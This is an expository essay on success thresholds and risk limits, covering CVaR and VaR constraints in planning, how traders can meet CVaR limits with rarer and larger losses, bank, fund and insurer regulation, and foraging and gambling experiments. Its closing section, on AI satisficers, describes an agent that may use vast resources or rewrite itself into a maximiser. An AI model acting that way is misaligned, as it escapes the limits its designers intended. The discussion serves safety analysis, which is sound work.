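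Such an agent needn't follow its old plan blindly. In *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) add the agent's current limit to the state and let it change at each step, provided that the changes average zero, as they do for the delivery robot. The rest of the plan is then optimal for the agent's current limit. This restores mathematical consistency, but it wouldn't persuade someone who objects to the lottery winner's limit of 10,000%, which comes from the same kind of updating.

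Whether recursive constraints are worth using depends largely on what the threshold is for. If an operator sends out 1,000 rovers and pays for all the wheels, the average damage matters, and in the simplified example recursive constraints would lower the reward by 2 units per rover without reducing the damage. But the safety of other trips doesn't make an 80% chance of a crash any more acceptable to a passenger.

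Recursive constraints also help when the designers' probabilities are wrong. The original policy relies on clear readings to offset the warnings. If warnings came in 70% of runs instead of 50%, and were just as reliable, the expected cost of always taking tunnel A would be 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, which is over the limit, while the cost of the detour would still be 5.

Committing to a plan also does little good if the agent later abandons it. The rover that planned for tunnel A and then reconsidered earned about half as much as the one that carried out its plan, and about 40% less than the one that took the detour. If designers expect an agent to replan with a fresh limit whenever it learns something, they should have it account for those later changes of plan from the start.

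## Does replacing the threshold with CVaR remove the incentive?

CVaR is the average loss over the worst cases (for example, the worst 5%), so it reflects the size of failures as well as their probability. A limit on CVaR therefore rules out many plans that a success threshold allows. But an agent that doesn't much mind extreme losses can often stay within the limit by making its losses rarer as they get larger.

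### How CVaR registers the size of a loss

The CVaR of a loss D is the lowest value of c + E[max(D − c, 0)] / q over all c, a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999). Here c can be thought of as a reserve that the agent sets aside. Raising the reserve by one unit adds 1 to the first term and reduces the second by P(D > c)/q. The total therefore falls as long as losses exceed the reserve with probability above q, so the best reserve is the VaR. The second term then adds the average amount by which the worst cases exceed the VaR, so the total is the average loss in those cases.

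With CVaR, the size of a failure matters as well as its probability. If CVaR averages the worst 5% of cases and a failure has a probability of 1%, each extra unit of damage adds 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 to CVaR once the failure is among those cases, while VaR stays the same. A CVaR limit also implies a probability threshold, because CVaR is never lower than VaR. An agent with a CVaR limit of 10 can lose more than 10 in at most 5% of cases.

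CVaR is also easier to minimise. For a portfolio, the expression in the formula is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest, as it can with VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that a computer can sample possible market outcomes and then minimise CVaR over that sample with a linear programme.

For normally distributed losses, the choice between VaR and CVaR makes little difference. At a tail share of 5%, VaR is the mean loss plus 1.64 standard deviations, and CVaR is the mean plus 2.06. Among portfolios with the same expected return, the one with the smallest standard deviation therefore minimises both. The choice matters more for positions such as options, which can combine frequent small gains with rare large losses.

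### The change in bank rules

In May 2012, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed replacing VaR with CVaR in calculating how much capital banks must hold against possible trading losses. Its main complaint, which Herdegen and colleagues quote, was VaR's "inability to capture 'tail risk'". The Committee expected practical difficulties with CVaR but thought the benefits outweighed them. The second draft of its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (FRTB) kept the change and based the calculation on a period of severe financial stress.

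The Committee adopted the new standards in January 2016 and revised them in 2019, but several major jurisdictions have not yet applied them. Canada and Japan already apply them, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The EU has postponed the capital rules twice and will apply them from January 2027. Britain plans to start with a standardised method in 2027 and to add banks' internal models in 2028. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026 without a starting date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, report that the lack of a date makes it hard for banks' risk teams to secure resources for the work.

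Banks calculate their own CVaR for these rules only if they use internal models. Under the standardised method, regulators supply the main risk assumptions. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that BMO and UBS chose the standardised method. Risk managers quoted in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) expect the latest reforms to increase the use of models only slightly. In the EU, banks whose requirements would rise can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase until the end of 2029. The details may still change. In December, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would probably drop a rebate for the standardised method.

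The reform has therefore produced little evidence so far of how banks behave under CVaR. It also differs from a fixed limit, because a bank can decide how much tail risk to take but has to hold more capital if its CVaR is higher.

### Minimising CVaR or staying within a limit

The three plans from the first example have CVaRs of 2, 10 and 1,000. An agent that minimises CVaR picks plan A. An agent that wants the highest savings and has a CVaR limit of 10 can no longer pick plan C, so it takes B. When the plans are fixed, both uses of CVaR exclude the catastrophic one.

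The agent that minimises CVaR always has a reason to reduce its worst losses, however small they are. It ignores everything outside the tail, so it would turn down a large benefit in 95% of cases to avoid a slightly larger loss in the other 5%. The agent with a limit still pursues its savings, and has no reason to reduce tail losses further once it meets the limit.

This matters when the agent can design its own plans. If the probability of damage is at most 5% and no outcome is a gain, CVaR is the expected damage divided by 0.05, so a CVaR limit of 10 caps expected damage at 0.5. A 5% chance of damage of 10, a 0.1% chance of 500, and a 0.01% chance of 5,000 all have a CVaR of 10, so the limit allows the agent to choose any of them.

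### CVaR over many steps

An agent in an MDP can minimise the CVaR of its total cost over a run, but it can't do this by minimising CVaR separately at each step. The formula offers a way around the problem. Once c is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average of max(total cost − c, 0), and it can do that by working backwards. In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), Bäuerle and Ott make this possible by adding a running total to the state. One way to do so is to track the remaining budget b, as Lu and Yi did for the power line:

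v(s, b, t) = the minimum over a of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′, b − cost of this step, t + 1).

Here v is the lowest average overspend the agent can achieve. At the end of a run, v equals the overspend, or 0 if there is none. The agent solves the problem for each possible starting budget c and chooses the budget with the lowest c + v/q.

Each further unit of overspending counts towards CVaR, so an agent that minimises CVaR has a reason to limit the damage after it has failed, unlike an agent with only a chance constraint.

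A CVaR limit is less effective at preventing extreme runs. In the ten-day mission, a careful day earns 1 and a day in the forbidden zone earns 10. Suppose the agent may spend an average of one day in the zone over the worst 5% of its runs. It can enter on the last day in 5% of runs, or stay for all ten days in 0.5% of them. Either plan raises its average reward by 0.45, compared with the 4.5 allowed by the 5% threshold. The CVaR limit makes ten-day violations ten times rarer than the threshold did, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one-day violations.

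CVaR can also lead an agent to change its plan. Suppose a robot minimises the CVaR of its costs at a tail share of 10%. Half of its runs cost nothing. In the other half, it meets a roadblock and can take either a detour that costs 12 or a shortcut that costs 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise.

| | CVaR at the start | CVaR at the roadblock |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to take the detour | 12 | 12 |
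| Plan to take the shortcut | 10 | 20 |

At the start, the shortcut leads to a cost of 20 in only 5% of runs, so it looks better. At the roadblock, the risk has doubled to 10%, and a robot that recalculates will take the detour. Bäuerle and Ott's method avoids the switch because the robot keeps the c it chose at the start, which here is 0. This commits the robot to its original plan, which raises the same objection as the rover that drives into a tunnel after seeing rocks.

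Another popular method was meant to avoid the running total. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) split the tail share among the possible next states and let the agent solve a smaller CVaR problem in each. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed that this split is valid for calculating the CVaR of a given policy but can fail when the agent uses it to find the best policy, however finely the computer divides the tail share.

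To see why, suppose the runs without a roadblock in the robot's problem cost 10 instead of nothing. The detour now has a CVaR of 12 and the shortcut a CVaR of 15, so the detour is better. The faulty method looks for the least favourable split of the tail share, but lets the robot choose its action after seeing the split. The robot chooses the detour if the roadblock gets a small part of the tail share, and the shortcut if it gets a large part, because the shortcut's rare cost then counts for less. The method gives a CVaR of about 11.7, which neither action can achieve. The two actions also tie at the least favourable split, so the robot may take the shortcut.

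Hau and colleagues show that a similar split does work for VaR. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2025), by some of the same researchers, uses it to build a learning method that doesn't require the transition probabilities. In this respect, VaR, which ignores the size of tail losses, is easier to optimise step by step than CVaR.

Many agents that learn to optimise CVaR by trial and error have a different weakness, because they learn only from the worst few per cent of their practice runs. If a robot usually gets stuck but finds a way out in 3% of runs, those successes are never among the worst 5%, so the robot learns nothing from them. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. To counter it, they start by training on a larger share of the runs and gradually narrow it to the worst few per cent.

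*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the runs but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. With the right cap, this gives the same best policy as optimizing CVaR directly, and it improved results in the paper's tests. These training problems are more likely to leave an agent stuck with a poor policy than to make it reckless.

### Rarer and larger losses

A trader can use gains to hide a loss from CVaR. Suppose the tail share is 5%, the CVaR limit is 10, and the trader gains 1 in all cases except one, which has a probability of 0.1%. The worst 5% of cases then consists mostly of gains. A loss of 549 in the exceptional case gives

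CVaR = (0.001 × 549 − 0.049 × 1) / 0.05 = 10.

If the exceptional case has a probability of only 0.01%, the loss can be 5,499:

CVaR = (0.0001 × 5,499 − 0.0499 × 1) / 0.05 = 10.

Whether an agent would want the rarer, larger loss depends on its preferences. The next table compares three agents. The first maximises its average result. The second values a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −2√x, so a loss four times as large counts only twice as much. The third is risk-averse and maximises its average result minus a thousandth of its average squared loss.

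| Probability of the loss | Size of the loss | Average result | Value to the second agent | Value to the risk-averse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 549 | 0.45 | 0.952 | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 5,499 | 0.45 | 0.985 | −2.6 |
| 0.001% | 54,999 | 0.45 | 0.995 | −30 |

The first agent is indifferent between the plans, so for this agent the limit permits a catastrophe but doesn't reward it. The second agent prefers the plan with the largest loss. The third prefers the plan with the smallest loss, and would rather do nothing than accept either of the other plans.

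In an example from Herdegen and colleagues, a trader loses 4 with a probability of 1% and otherwise gains 1. CVaR at a tail share of 5% is zero because the gains within that tail cancel the loss, and it stays zero if the trader multiplies the position by a million. Herdegen and colleagues point out that such a measure protects a bank's creditors poorly, since they suffer from its losses but have no direct share in its gains.

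The second agent has an S-shaped utility function, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed to describe how people respond to gains and losses. People often become less sensitive to each further unit of loss. Limited liability can have a similar effect on someone who is rational, since a trader may lose their job whether the bank loses a million or a billion.

Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove that a CVaR limit doesn't lower what such a trader can attain. With or without the limit, the trader can get as close as it likes to the highest value its utility function allows. The theorem has three main assumptions:

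- The trader's dislike of losses grows no faster than some power of the loss below 1, such as its square root.
- The trader can buy or sell a payoff in any state and can lose any amount.
- Protection against the worst states sells for more and more, relative to their probability, as the states become more extreme, without any upper limit.

The proof uses plans like those in the table, with the same gain in nearly every case and one rare loss. If the loss has probability a, the CVaR limit allows its size to grow roughly in proportion to 1/a. The trader's dislike of the loss grows only in proportion to about (1/a)^η, where η is below 1. The loss therefore lowers expected utility by an amount roughly proportional to a × (1/a)^η = a^(1−η), which shrinks to zero as the loss becomes rarer. With the square root (η = 1/2), a loss that is ten times larger and ten times rarer reduces the trader's expected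 utility by only about a third as much.

### How selling protection pays for the gain

The third assumption matters because the trader also has to pay for its gain. Suppose it starts with nothing and earns no interest on cash. It sells protection that pays 550 in a state with a probability of 0.1%, for a premium of 1. It loses 549 in that state and ends with 1 in every other. It only needs a buyer who will pay 1/550, or about 0.18%, per unit of protection, which is 1.8 times the probability of a payout.

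More generally, let k be the premium and m the price of protection divided by the probability of the state. The trader's CVaR is

CVaR = k × (20/m − 1),

where 20 is 1 divided by the tail share. If m is 1, a limit of 10 allows a gain of about 0.53. At m = 10, it allows a gain of 10. Once m reaches 20, CVaR is zero or negative for any premium, and the trader can sell as much protection as it likes. Above 20, even an agent that *minimises* CVaR would sell without end, because each further sale lowers its CVaR. Armstrong and colleagues relate the failure of CVaR limits to opportunities of this kind, in which a position costs nothing, shows no risk by the chosen measure and still has a chance of making money.

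How soon m reaches 20 depends on the market. The table uses a stock with an expected annual return of 8%, a volatility of 20% and normally distributed log returns, as in the example of the investor with a deadline. The trader sells protection against the stock's worst results over one year.

| Probability of the state | Price divided by probability | Largest gain with a CVaR limit of 10 | Loss in that state |
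|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 610 |
| 0.01% | 4.5 | 2.9 | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | 6.7 | 5.0 | 750,000 |
| 1 in 280 million | 10 | 10 | 280 million |
| 1 in 50 trillion | 20 | No limit | No limit |

No one can estimate a probability of 1 in 50 trillion, let alone sell separate protection against a state that rare. If the rarest state the trader can sell protection against has a probability of 0.1%, the limit caps the trader's gain at 2.2. So for this stock and horizon, the theorem is much weaker in practice than it sounds.

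The horizon makes a large difference, though. Over ten years, m reaches 20 when the stock falls by roughly 65% or more, which has a probability of about 0.4%. Over ten trading days, m would reach 20 only after a fall of about 37 standard deviations. If crash protection were more expensive, smaller falls would be enough to cause the problem at every horizon.

Armstrong and Brigo accept that complete markets are an idealisation and that the infinitely bad results in their model would only be very bad in practice. They argue that risk managers who rely on CVaR should still be able to explain which features of real markets make CVaR limits work.

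If CVaR counted gains as zero, the trader could no longer use them to offset its loss. With a limit of 10, the largest gain would be about half of m, or around 10 in the ten-year example, instead of being unbounded. The trader could still exchange frequent small losses for rare large ones.

### Why a convex penalty can bind

With a convex penalty, a loss that is ten times larger and ten times rarer counts for more. Suppose the trader's expected *squared* loss may not exceed 300, which is about what a 0.1% chance of losing 549 gives. At a probability of 0.01%, the largest permitted loss is about 1,730 instead of 5,499.

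Under CVaR, the trader raises less money by accepting rarer losses. In the one-year example, it can raise about 2.0 by accepting a loss in the worst 0.1% of states, 0.8 from the worst 0.01%, and 0.1 from the worst millionth. As losses get rarer, the price of protection rises relative to the probability of the loss, but not fast enough to make up for the smaller permitted loss. The trader can never raise more than about 19, no matter how it spreads its losses over the states.

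Armstrong and Brigo prove a general version of this result for traders with limited liability. If the penalty is the loss to the power γ, with γ above 1, the cap binds when the average of

(price divided by probability)^(γ/(γ − 1))

over all states is finite. Very high prices must therefore be rare enough. The result also requires that no finite amount of money could bring the trader to the highest value of its utility function, since a trader who can already get everything it wants has no use for the extra funds. In the standard stock model, the price condition holds for every power above 1, so even a slightly convex penalty is enough.

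The penalty doesn't change the trader's preferences. The trader still doesn't mind extreme losses, but can no longer use them to fund unlimited gains. If a risk manager has such a penalty in mind but imposes only a CVaR limit, the expected penalty grows without bound as the trader's plans reach ever higher utility.

### Limits enforced throughout trading

Armstrong and Brigo's theorem concerns a limit on the final result. Armstrong and colleagues also study a CVaR limit under constant review, like the VaR limit of Cuoco, He and Isaenko. If the trader can hold only stock and cash, this limit reduces what it can attain, at least at some levels of wealth, provided that the stock's reward for risk isn't too high. With zero interest and a tail share of 5%, the condition is

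κ < 2.06 / √Δ,

where Δ is the period, in years, over which the risk manager estimates losses. For ten trading days the right side is about 10, far above the 0.4 of the stock in the example. The condition would fail for that stock only if the period were longer than about 26 years.

The limit again works by capping the position, so the trader can't build the enormous holding needed to produce a rare, enormous loss. The size of the limit determines how large a position the trader can take, but doesn't affect whether the condition holds.

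Some gambling remains within the cap. When the stock earns no more than cash, a trader holds the largest position allowed while losing money and sells everything once gains are large enough. A tighter limit shrinks the position and makes the trader stop gambling sooner.

In a numerical example, Armstrong and colleagues calculate how a risk-averse manager would value the trader's activity. Permitting a little risk makes the manager better off than no trading, because the stock has a positive expected return. But once the CVaR limit exceeds about 130% of the trader's starting capital, the manager would prefer the trader to stay in cash. By their formula, that limit lets the trader hold stock worth about six times its starting capital.

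Derivatives remove the protection again. A trader who can buy any derivative chooses one that comfortably meets the CVaR limit but has a small chance of an extreme loss. If the market moves towards that loss and the position reaches the limit, the trader exchanges it for another derivative that meets the limit but has an even larger, less likely loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can do this with a finite number of exchanges. The strategy resembles doubling the stake after each lost bet. It depends on the same assumptions about prices and unlimited losses as the original theorem, so a trader who had to post collateral might have to stop early. As alternatives, Armstrong and colleagues suggest stress tests or a convex penalty that the manager applies throughout trading.

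### When losses have a floor

The theorem also fails if the trader can't lose more than it has. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization* (Chen, Stadje and Zhang, 2020) studies a company much like Nguyen's insurer. Its owners have limited liability, and without regulation it plans to have nothing in the worst states. If a limit on the size of losses binds, it makes default less likely, as a VaR limit does. But neither limit gives the company a reason to leave anything for its lenders in the states where it still defaults.

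Chen and colleagues call their second limit expected shortfall, but it is Basak and Shapiro's cap on the present value of losses below a required level. They prove that for every VaR limit there is a cap that leads to exactly the same plan, as long as the required level is no higher than the smallest amount the unregulated company would keep in states where it stays solvent.

For example, suppose the required level is 90, interest is 5%, κ is 0.4 and the horizon is one year. A VaR limit with a failure allowance of 1% leads to the same plan as a loss cap of about 2.3, the cost of having 90 in the worst 1% of states. The company falls short only when it loses everything, so limiting the size of its losses amounts to limiting their probability.

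If the required level is higher, the company may fall short without losing everything. The plans can then differ because the cap, unlike the VaR limit, counts how far the company falls short. They also differ for a risk-averse company that cares about its total wealth, like Basak and Shapiro's investor.

VaR and CVaR limits set at matching levels also lead to the same choice when losses are normally distributed. The two kinds of limit also lead to the same choice for the constantly reviewed positions in the model of Cuoco, He and Isaenko. In both cases the agent can change the scale of its losses but not the shape of their distribution, so it can't meet a CVaR limit by making losses rarer and larger.

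## Do people, firms and animals under thresholds take larger risks?

Unlike the agents in these models, animals, people and firms don't know every probability or always find the best plan, so we need experiments and market data to learn whether thresholds make them gamble. Most studies are of agents that have a target, such as enough food to survive the night, but no minimum probability of reaching it. Most also measure how much results vary, though a more variable plan doesn't always have a worse tail. Only some of the work on funds, banks and insurers involves a limit on a probability.

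### Birds in winter

A small bird in winter must eat enough during the day to survive the night. Suppose it needs reserves of 30 units at dusk, and can choose between steady and variable food with the same average. If its reserves at dusk are roughly normally distributed, with mean m and standard deviation σ,

P(survival) = Φ((m − 30)/σ).

| Average reserves at dusk | Steady food (σ = 1) | Variable food (σ = 4) |
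|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98% | 69% |
| 28 | 2% | 31% |

The bird should therefore take the steady food if the average is enough to keep it alive, and the variable food if it isn't. Biologists call this the energy budget rule. The same logic supports bold play at bad odds, where there is also a target but no required probability of reaching it. The hungry bird's gamble adds variance but makes starvation less likely.

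Caraco, Martindale and Whittam reported such a switch in 1980 in yellow-eyed juncos, a North American songbird. Caraco then ran three series of aviary experiments on a related species, reported in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (1981). The birds chose between a steady amount of food and a variable amount with the same average, and Caraco varied how long they went without food beforehand and how fast they could eat. They preferred the steady food when they gained energy faster than they needed, and the variable food when they gained it too slowly. When intake just matched their needs, they preferred the steady food or were indifferent.

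Stewart and Day (2014) report that Caraco's juncos preferred the constant food in 26 of 34 trials. They attribute this to diminishing returns, since each extra seed gives the bird less energy than the one before. A bird with no threshold would show the same preference, so only the switch supports the rule.

Most later experiments did not find the predicted switch. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) reviewed 59 studies of animals choosing between steady and variable food. When the amount varied, the animals usually avoided risk and were sometimes indifferent to it. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a 2013 count by Kacelnik and El Mouden, in which only 10 of 35 studies found the switch. Houston and Rosenström caution that the experimenters made the predictions themselves, and that these may not fit the environment in which the animals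 evolved.

A more specific objection is that monkeys and people often abandon a variable option after a loss. Houston and Rosenström point out that the rule never predicts this. Under the rule, a bird that gambles and loses is even further below the level it needs, so it should gamble again.

A second goal can also limit gambling. Rufous hummingbirds prefer a moderately variable option to both a steady and a highly variable one, and one explanation is that they need some energy to survive and more to breed. In an example from the same review, starvation is worth 0, survival 5, and survival with breeding 7. Steady food ensures only survival, so it is worth 5. A moderate gamble that ensures survival and allows breeding half the time is worth 6 on average, while a large gamble that leads equally often to breeding or starvation is worth 3.5.

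### People choosing between gambles

Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1980), in *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior*, tested whether people treat zero as a threshold. They offered 30 students pairs of gambles with the same average, then added the same sum to every outcome or subtracted it. The table shows one pair, in dollars.

| Change | Riskier gamble | Safer gamble | Share choosing the riskier gamble |
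|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | 50%: 74; 10%: 30; 40%: −25 | 30%: 40; 50%: 30; 20%: 15 | 17% |
| None | 50%: 44; 10%: 0; 40%: −55 | 30%: 10; 50%: 0; 20%: −15 | 37% |
| −30 | 50%: 14; 10%: −30; 40%: −85 | 30%: −20; 50%: −30; 20%: −45 | 67% |

In the last row, the safer gamble always loses money. Two-thirds of the students preferred the other gamble, which had a 50% chance of winning $14 and a 40% chance of losing $85. It has more variance and also a worse tail, since the safer gamble could lose no more than $45. The students showed little sign of reversing their choices when the change moved both gambles across zero, or neither.

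The effect was stronger in a second experiment with 42 undergraduates. When the experimenters subtracted 25 from every outcome, 36 students in one pair of gambles and 37 in another chose a gamble that could win 5 or lose 85. Only 6 and 4 chose the corresponding gambles when the experimenters added 25 instead. A third experiment used 84 managers at European firms, about half of them vice presidents or above. They were asked to imagine the amounts in units of $100,000 and knew that their decisions would be judged against a return of zero. Their choice of the riskier gambles rose from 35% to 66%.

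The gambles were hypothetical, and the students received a fixed payment or course credit, so they could not actually lose $85. Even so, of the ten who thought aloud as they chose, three took the certain loss for the pair in the table. One explained, "I don't want to lose $85." Payne and colleagues suggest that the possibility of a ruinous loss might override the wish to reach the target, but their gambles were too small to test this.

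These choices don't prove that people value crossing the line for its own sake. The agent from the CVaR example who values a gain of x at √x and a loss at −2√x would make both of the majority choices in the table's first and last rows, although its utility has no jump at zero. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, propose a model that does include such a jump. In their model, a person maximises

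E[u(X)] + a·P(success) − b·P(failure),

where success means reaching an aspiration level. If every outcome is either a success or a failure, this amounts to a bonus of a + b for success, like the bonus λ that enforced the investor's threshold. Here, though, the bonus is part of what the person wants and there is no required probability.

If utility jumps at zero, turning a tiny loss into a tiny gain should affect choices much more than the money involved would justify. *No aspiration to win*, by Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven, tested this prediction in two experiments that varied the number of outcomes and used both round and non-round probabilities. It found no support for an aspiration level at zero. People may still have aspiration levels elsewhere, particularly if someone pays them to reach one.

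Schneider's *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level* describes an experiment in which 89 people each ranked six lotteries under three conditions. In one, anyone whose preferred lotteries averaged at least $80 won a $2 prize. In another, only the two people with the highest winnings got prizes, of $15 and $5. Slightly more than half became more cautious with the easy target and sought risk when only the top two won. The rest didn't respond to the targets. The experiment shows that an explicit target can raise or lower some people's taste for variance. It doesn't test a minimum probability of success, and since the prizes could not be negative, no one risked a large loss.

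### Fund managers who are behind

Mutual fund managers compete in a similar way for much larger prizes. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new investments tend to go to the funds with the best results in a calendar year, and rise disproportionately towards the top of the rankings. A manager who is behind midway through the year may therefore gain a lot from a successful gamble.

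Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They found that funds behind at mid-year increased their volatility more during the rest of the year than funds that were ahead. However, the result came from monthly returns, which give only six observations per half-year.

In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Busse (2001) repeated the analysis with daily returns, which give a much more precise estimate of volatility, and the effect disappeared. He attributes the earlier result to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble or reverse the previous day's. For example, if gains tend to follow gains and losses tend to follow losses, they accumulate over a month, and monthly returns make a fund look more volatile than daily returns do.

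Busse's reanalysis didn't settle the matter, because Goriaev and colleagues found monthly tests more robust to autocorrelation than daily ones, as Jans and Otten (2005) report in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*. Managers may also have reasons to avoid gambling. *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Ma, Tang and Wang, 2024) lists career concerns and explicit contracts among managers' incentives, along with the wish to attract new money. A manager who fears dismissal may not want to risk falling further behind.

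Even if the original finding is right, it concerns a target that depends on how other funds perform. Higher volatility also doesn't show that a manager has accepted a risk of rare, extreme losses, because larger ordinary gains and losses raise volatility too.

### Funds with a VaR limit

Some European investment funds face a true probability threshold. Most funds sold to the general public in the EU are UCITS (undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities). Since 2010, EU rules have let them, under certain conditions, use an "absolute VaR" (value-at-risk) limit, which allows at most a 1% chance of losing more than 20% of the fund's value in 20 trading days. Other UCITS must directly limit their exposure through derivatives.

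The European Central Bank (ECB, 2019) found that funds choosing the VaR limit use derivatives to increase their leverage more than other UCITS do. Leverage magnifies both gains and losses, and the ECB adds that it makes investors respond more strongly to bad returns.

A value-at-risk (VaR) limit allows the most leverage in assets whose prices usually move little. If returns are normal with an average of about zero, the same limit that lets a fund hold about 1.5 times its assets in stocks with 20% annual volatility would let it hold about 7.6 times its assets in bonds with 4% volatility. But if the bonds suddenly fell by 10%, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution, the bond fund would lose about 76% of its value.

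Delano's *Esma flags rising leverage risks in Ucits and AIFs* reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found some UCITS funds under absolute value-at-risk (VaR) limits with gross leverage above 400%. A small group of these funds had higher risk profiles than hedge funds.

It is hard to say how much of this the VaR limit causes, because funds choose which rule to follow, and a manager who wants to use many derivatives has an obvious reason to pick VaR. Gross leverage can also overstate risk by counting derivatives that protect the fund. The ECB (2025) leaves interest-rate and currency contracts out of its own measure of leverage because funds use them extensively for hedging. The evidence therefore shows that funds under a true threshold have more leverage, which probably means more variance, but not that they moved their losses beyond the 1% cut-off.

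### Banks and insurers

Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2012), in *Bank regulation and stability*, examined how much tail risk the older VaR-based rules let banks take. They used past returns to calculate the VaR and CVaR of portfolios of Treasury bills, government and corporate bonds, and six groups of shares. They also applied two stress tests that banks often used, based on the 1987 stock market crash and the attacks of September 2001.

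Portfolios with substantial tail risk could meet the VaR limit, pass the stress tests, or both. No fixed VaR limit excluded all these portfolios while allowing a wide range of expected returns. A limit that varied with the portfolio's expected return worked better but still allowed some.

The threshold here is a true one and the worst losses do get larger, but this shows only what banks could do. Banks did suffer enormous trading losses in the financial crisis (UBS alone lost 25.8 billion Swiss francs in 2008), but they could have lost this much either by exploiting the limit or by underestimating the risk of their investments.

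Insurers in the EU follow a similar rule, Solvency II. They must hold enough capital to cover a loss that they should exceed only once in 200 years (Grochola and Schluetter, 2023). Weber (2018) argues in *Solvency II, or how to sweep the downside risk under the carpet* that firms can hide their downside risk from such a rule. Suppose a group has a 1.2% chance of losing 100, and three of its companies each agree to bear the loss in a different third of those cases. Each company then has only a 0.4% chance of a loss, which is below the 0.5% cut-off, so its VaR is zero even though the group's risk hasn't changed. Weber's argument is theoretical, like the calculations for banks.

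Firms may also be able to meet a threshold by changing their estimates instead of their investments. Grochola and Schluetter cite evidence that banks choose and calibrate their risk models to lower their reported risk, and note that Solvency II gives insurers many more options than the bank rules do.

Rules based on credit ratings provide better evidence of a worse tail. Iannotta, Pennacchi and Santos (2018), in *Ratings-Based Regulation and Systematic Risk Incentives*, argue that ratings mainly reflect expected losses from default and don't fully account for whether those losses come in a recession. For example, two portfolios might each hold 100 loans, with a 1% chance of default on each loan. In the first, defaults are independent. In the second, they happen only in a recession, which has a 5% probability and gives each loan a 20% chance of default. Both portfolios average one default,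 but in the worst 5% of cases the first averages between three and four defaults and the second averages 20. Lenders earn more interest on loans of the second kind, for the same reason that protection against a slump is expensive in the investor's problem.

Iannotta and colleagues studied the syndicated loans (large loans shared among several lenders) of 165 US banks. Among loans with the same rating, banks with less capital tended to choose those with more recession risk and higher interest. Iannotta and colleagues also summarise Becker and Ivashina's study of newly issued bonds rated A or better. Insurers bought 75% of the bonds in the lowest quarter by interest premium and 82% of those in the highest quarter, and this pattern was strongest among insurers with little capital.

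A capital requirement based on ratings leaves a gap similar to that left by a VaR limit, and these firms seem to have used it. But governments also insure bank deposits and guarantee many insurance policies, so a weakly capitalised firm can leave part of its worst losses to the state. Such a firm might have preferred recession risk even without the rule.

In *Adverse Impacts of Regulatory Reforms and Policy Remedies*, Jia, Wu and Zhao (2020) use a reform of Chinese insurance regulation to separate the effect of a rule from differences between firms. In their model, stricter regulation either makes all firms take less risk or makes those below a certain level of capital take more. They test this using the solvency ratios that each insurer reported in 2015 under both the old and the new system. The difference between the two ratios shows how much the reform tightened or relaxed the requirement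 for that insurer. Jia and colleagues conclude that tighter rules can increase risk-taking by weakly capitalised firms. But an insurer can take more risk just by buying more shares, which increases its ordinary losses as well as its extreme ones.

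## Do AI designs that settle for a success threshold avoid the problem?

Regulators impose thresholds on banks and insurers to make them more careful. AI safety researchers considered thresholds because they worried that an agent with a simple goal would be too careful, using ever more resources to make success slightly more certain.

The usual example is an agent that has to paint one car pink. *Mild optimization*, a reference article on the AI safety forum LessWrong, gives this agent a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the agent can never be completely sure of success, and it still ranks a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 above one that succeeds with probability 0.999.

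Suppose the agent can send out painting robots, each of which has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing. The probability of success is 0.9 with one robot, 0.99 with two and 0.999 with three, so the agent always prefers to send another. If turning all the matter within reach into pink cars made success even slightly more likely, it would prefer that too. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent can stop after sending two robots.

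Giving the agent a penalty for each robot would also work. If success is worth 1,000 points and the penalty is 1 point per robot, a fourth robot adds only 0.9 points of expected value before its penalty, so the agent stops at three. A threshold is attractive because nobody has to assign a value to success or to everything the agent might use up.

### What a satisficer is free to do

The threshold allows the agent to stop at two robots but doesn't require it to. *Mild optimization* points out that a success probability of 0.99999999 is also above 0.95, so the rule permits eight robots, or enough to fill a galaxy. It also permits the agent to rewrite itself as a maximiser or build one, since a maximiser would almost certainly get the car painted. The article describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer would accept remaining one but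 would also accept becoming something else.

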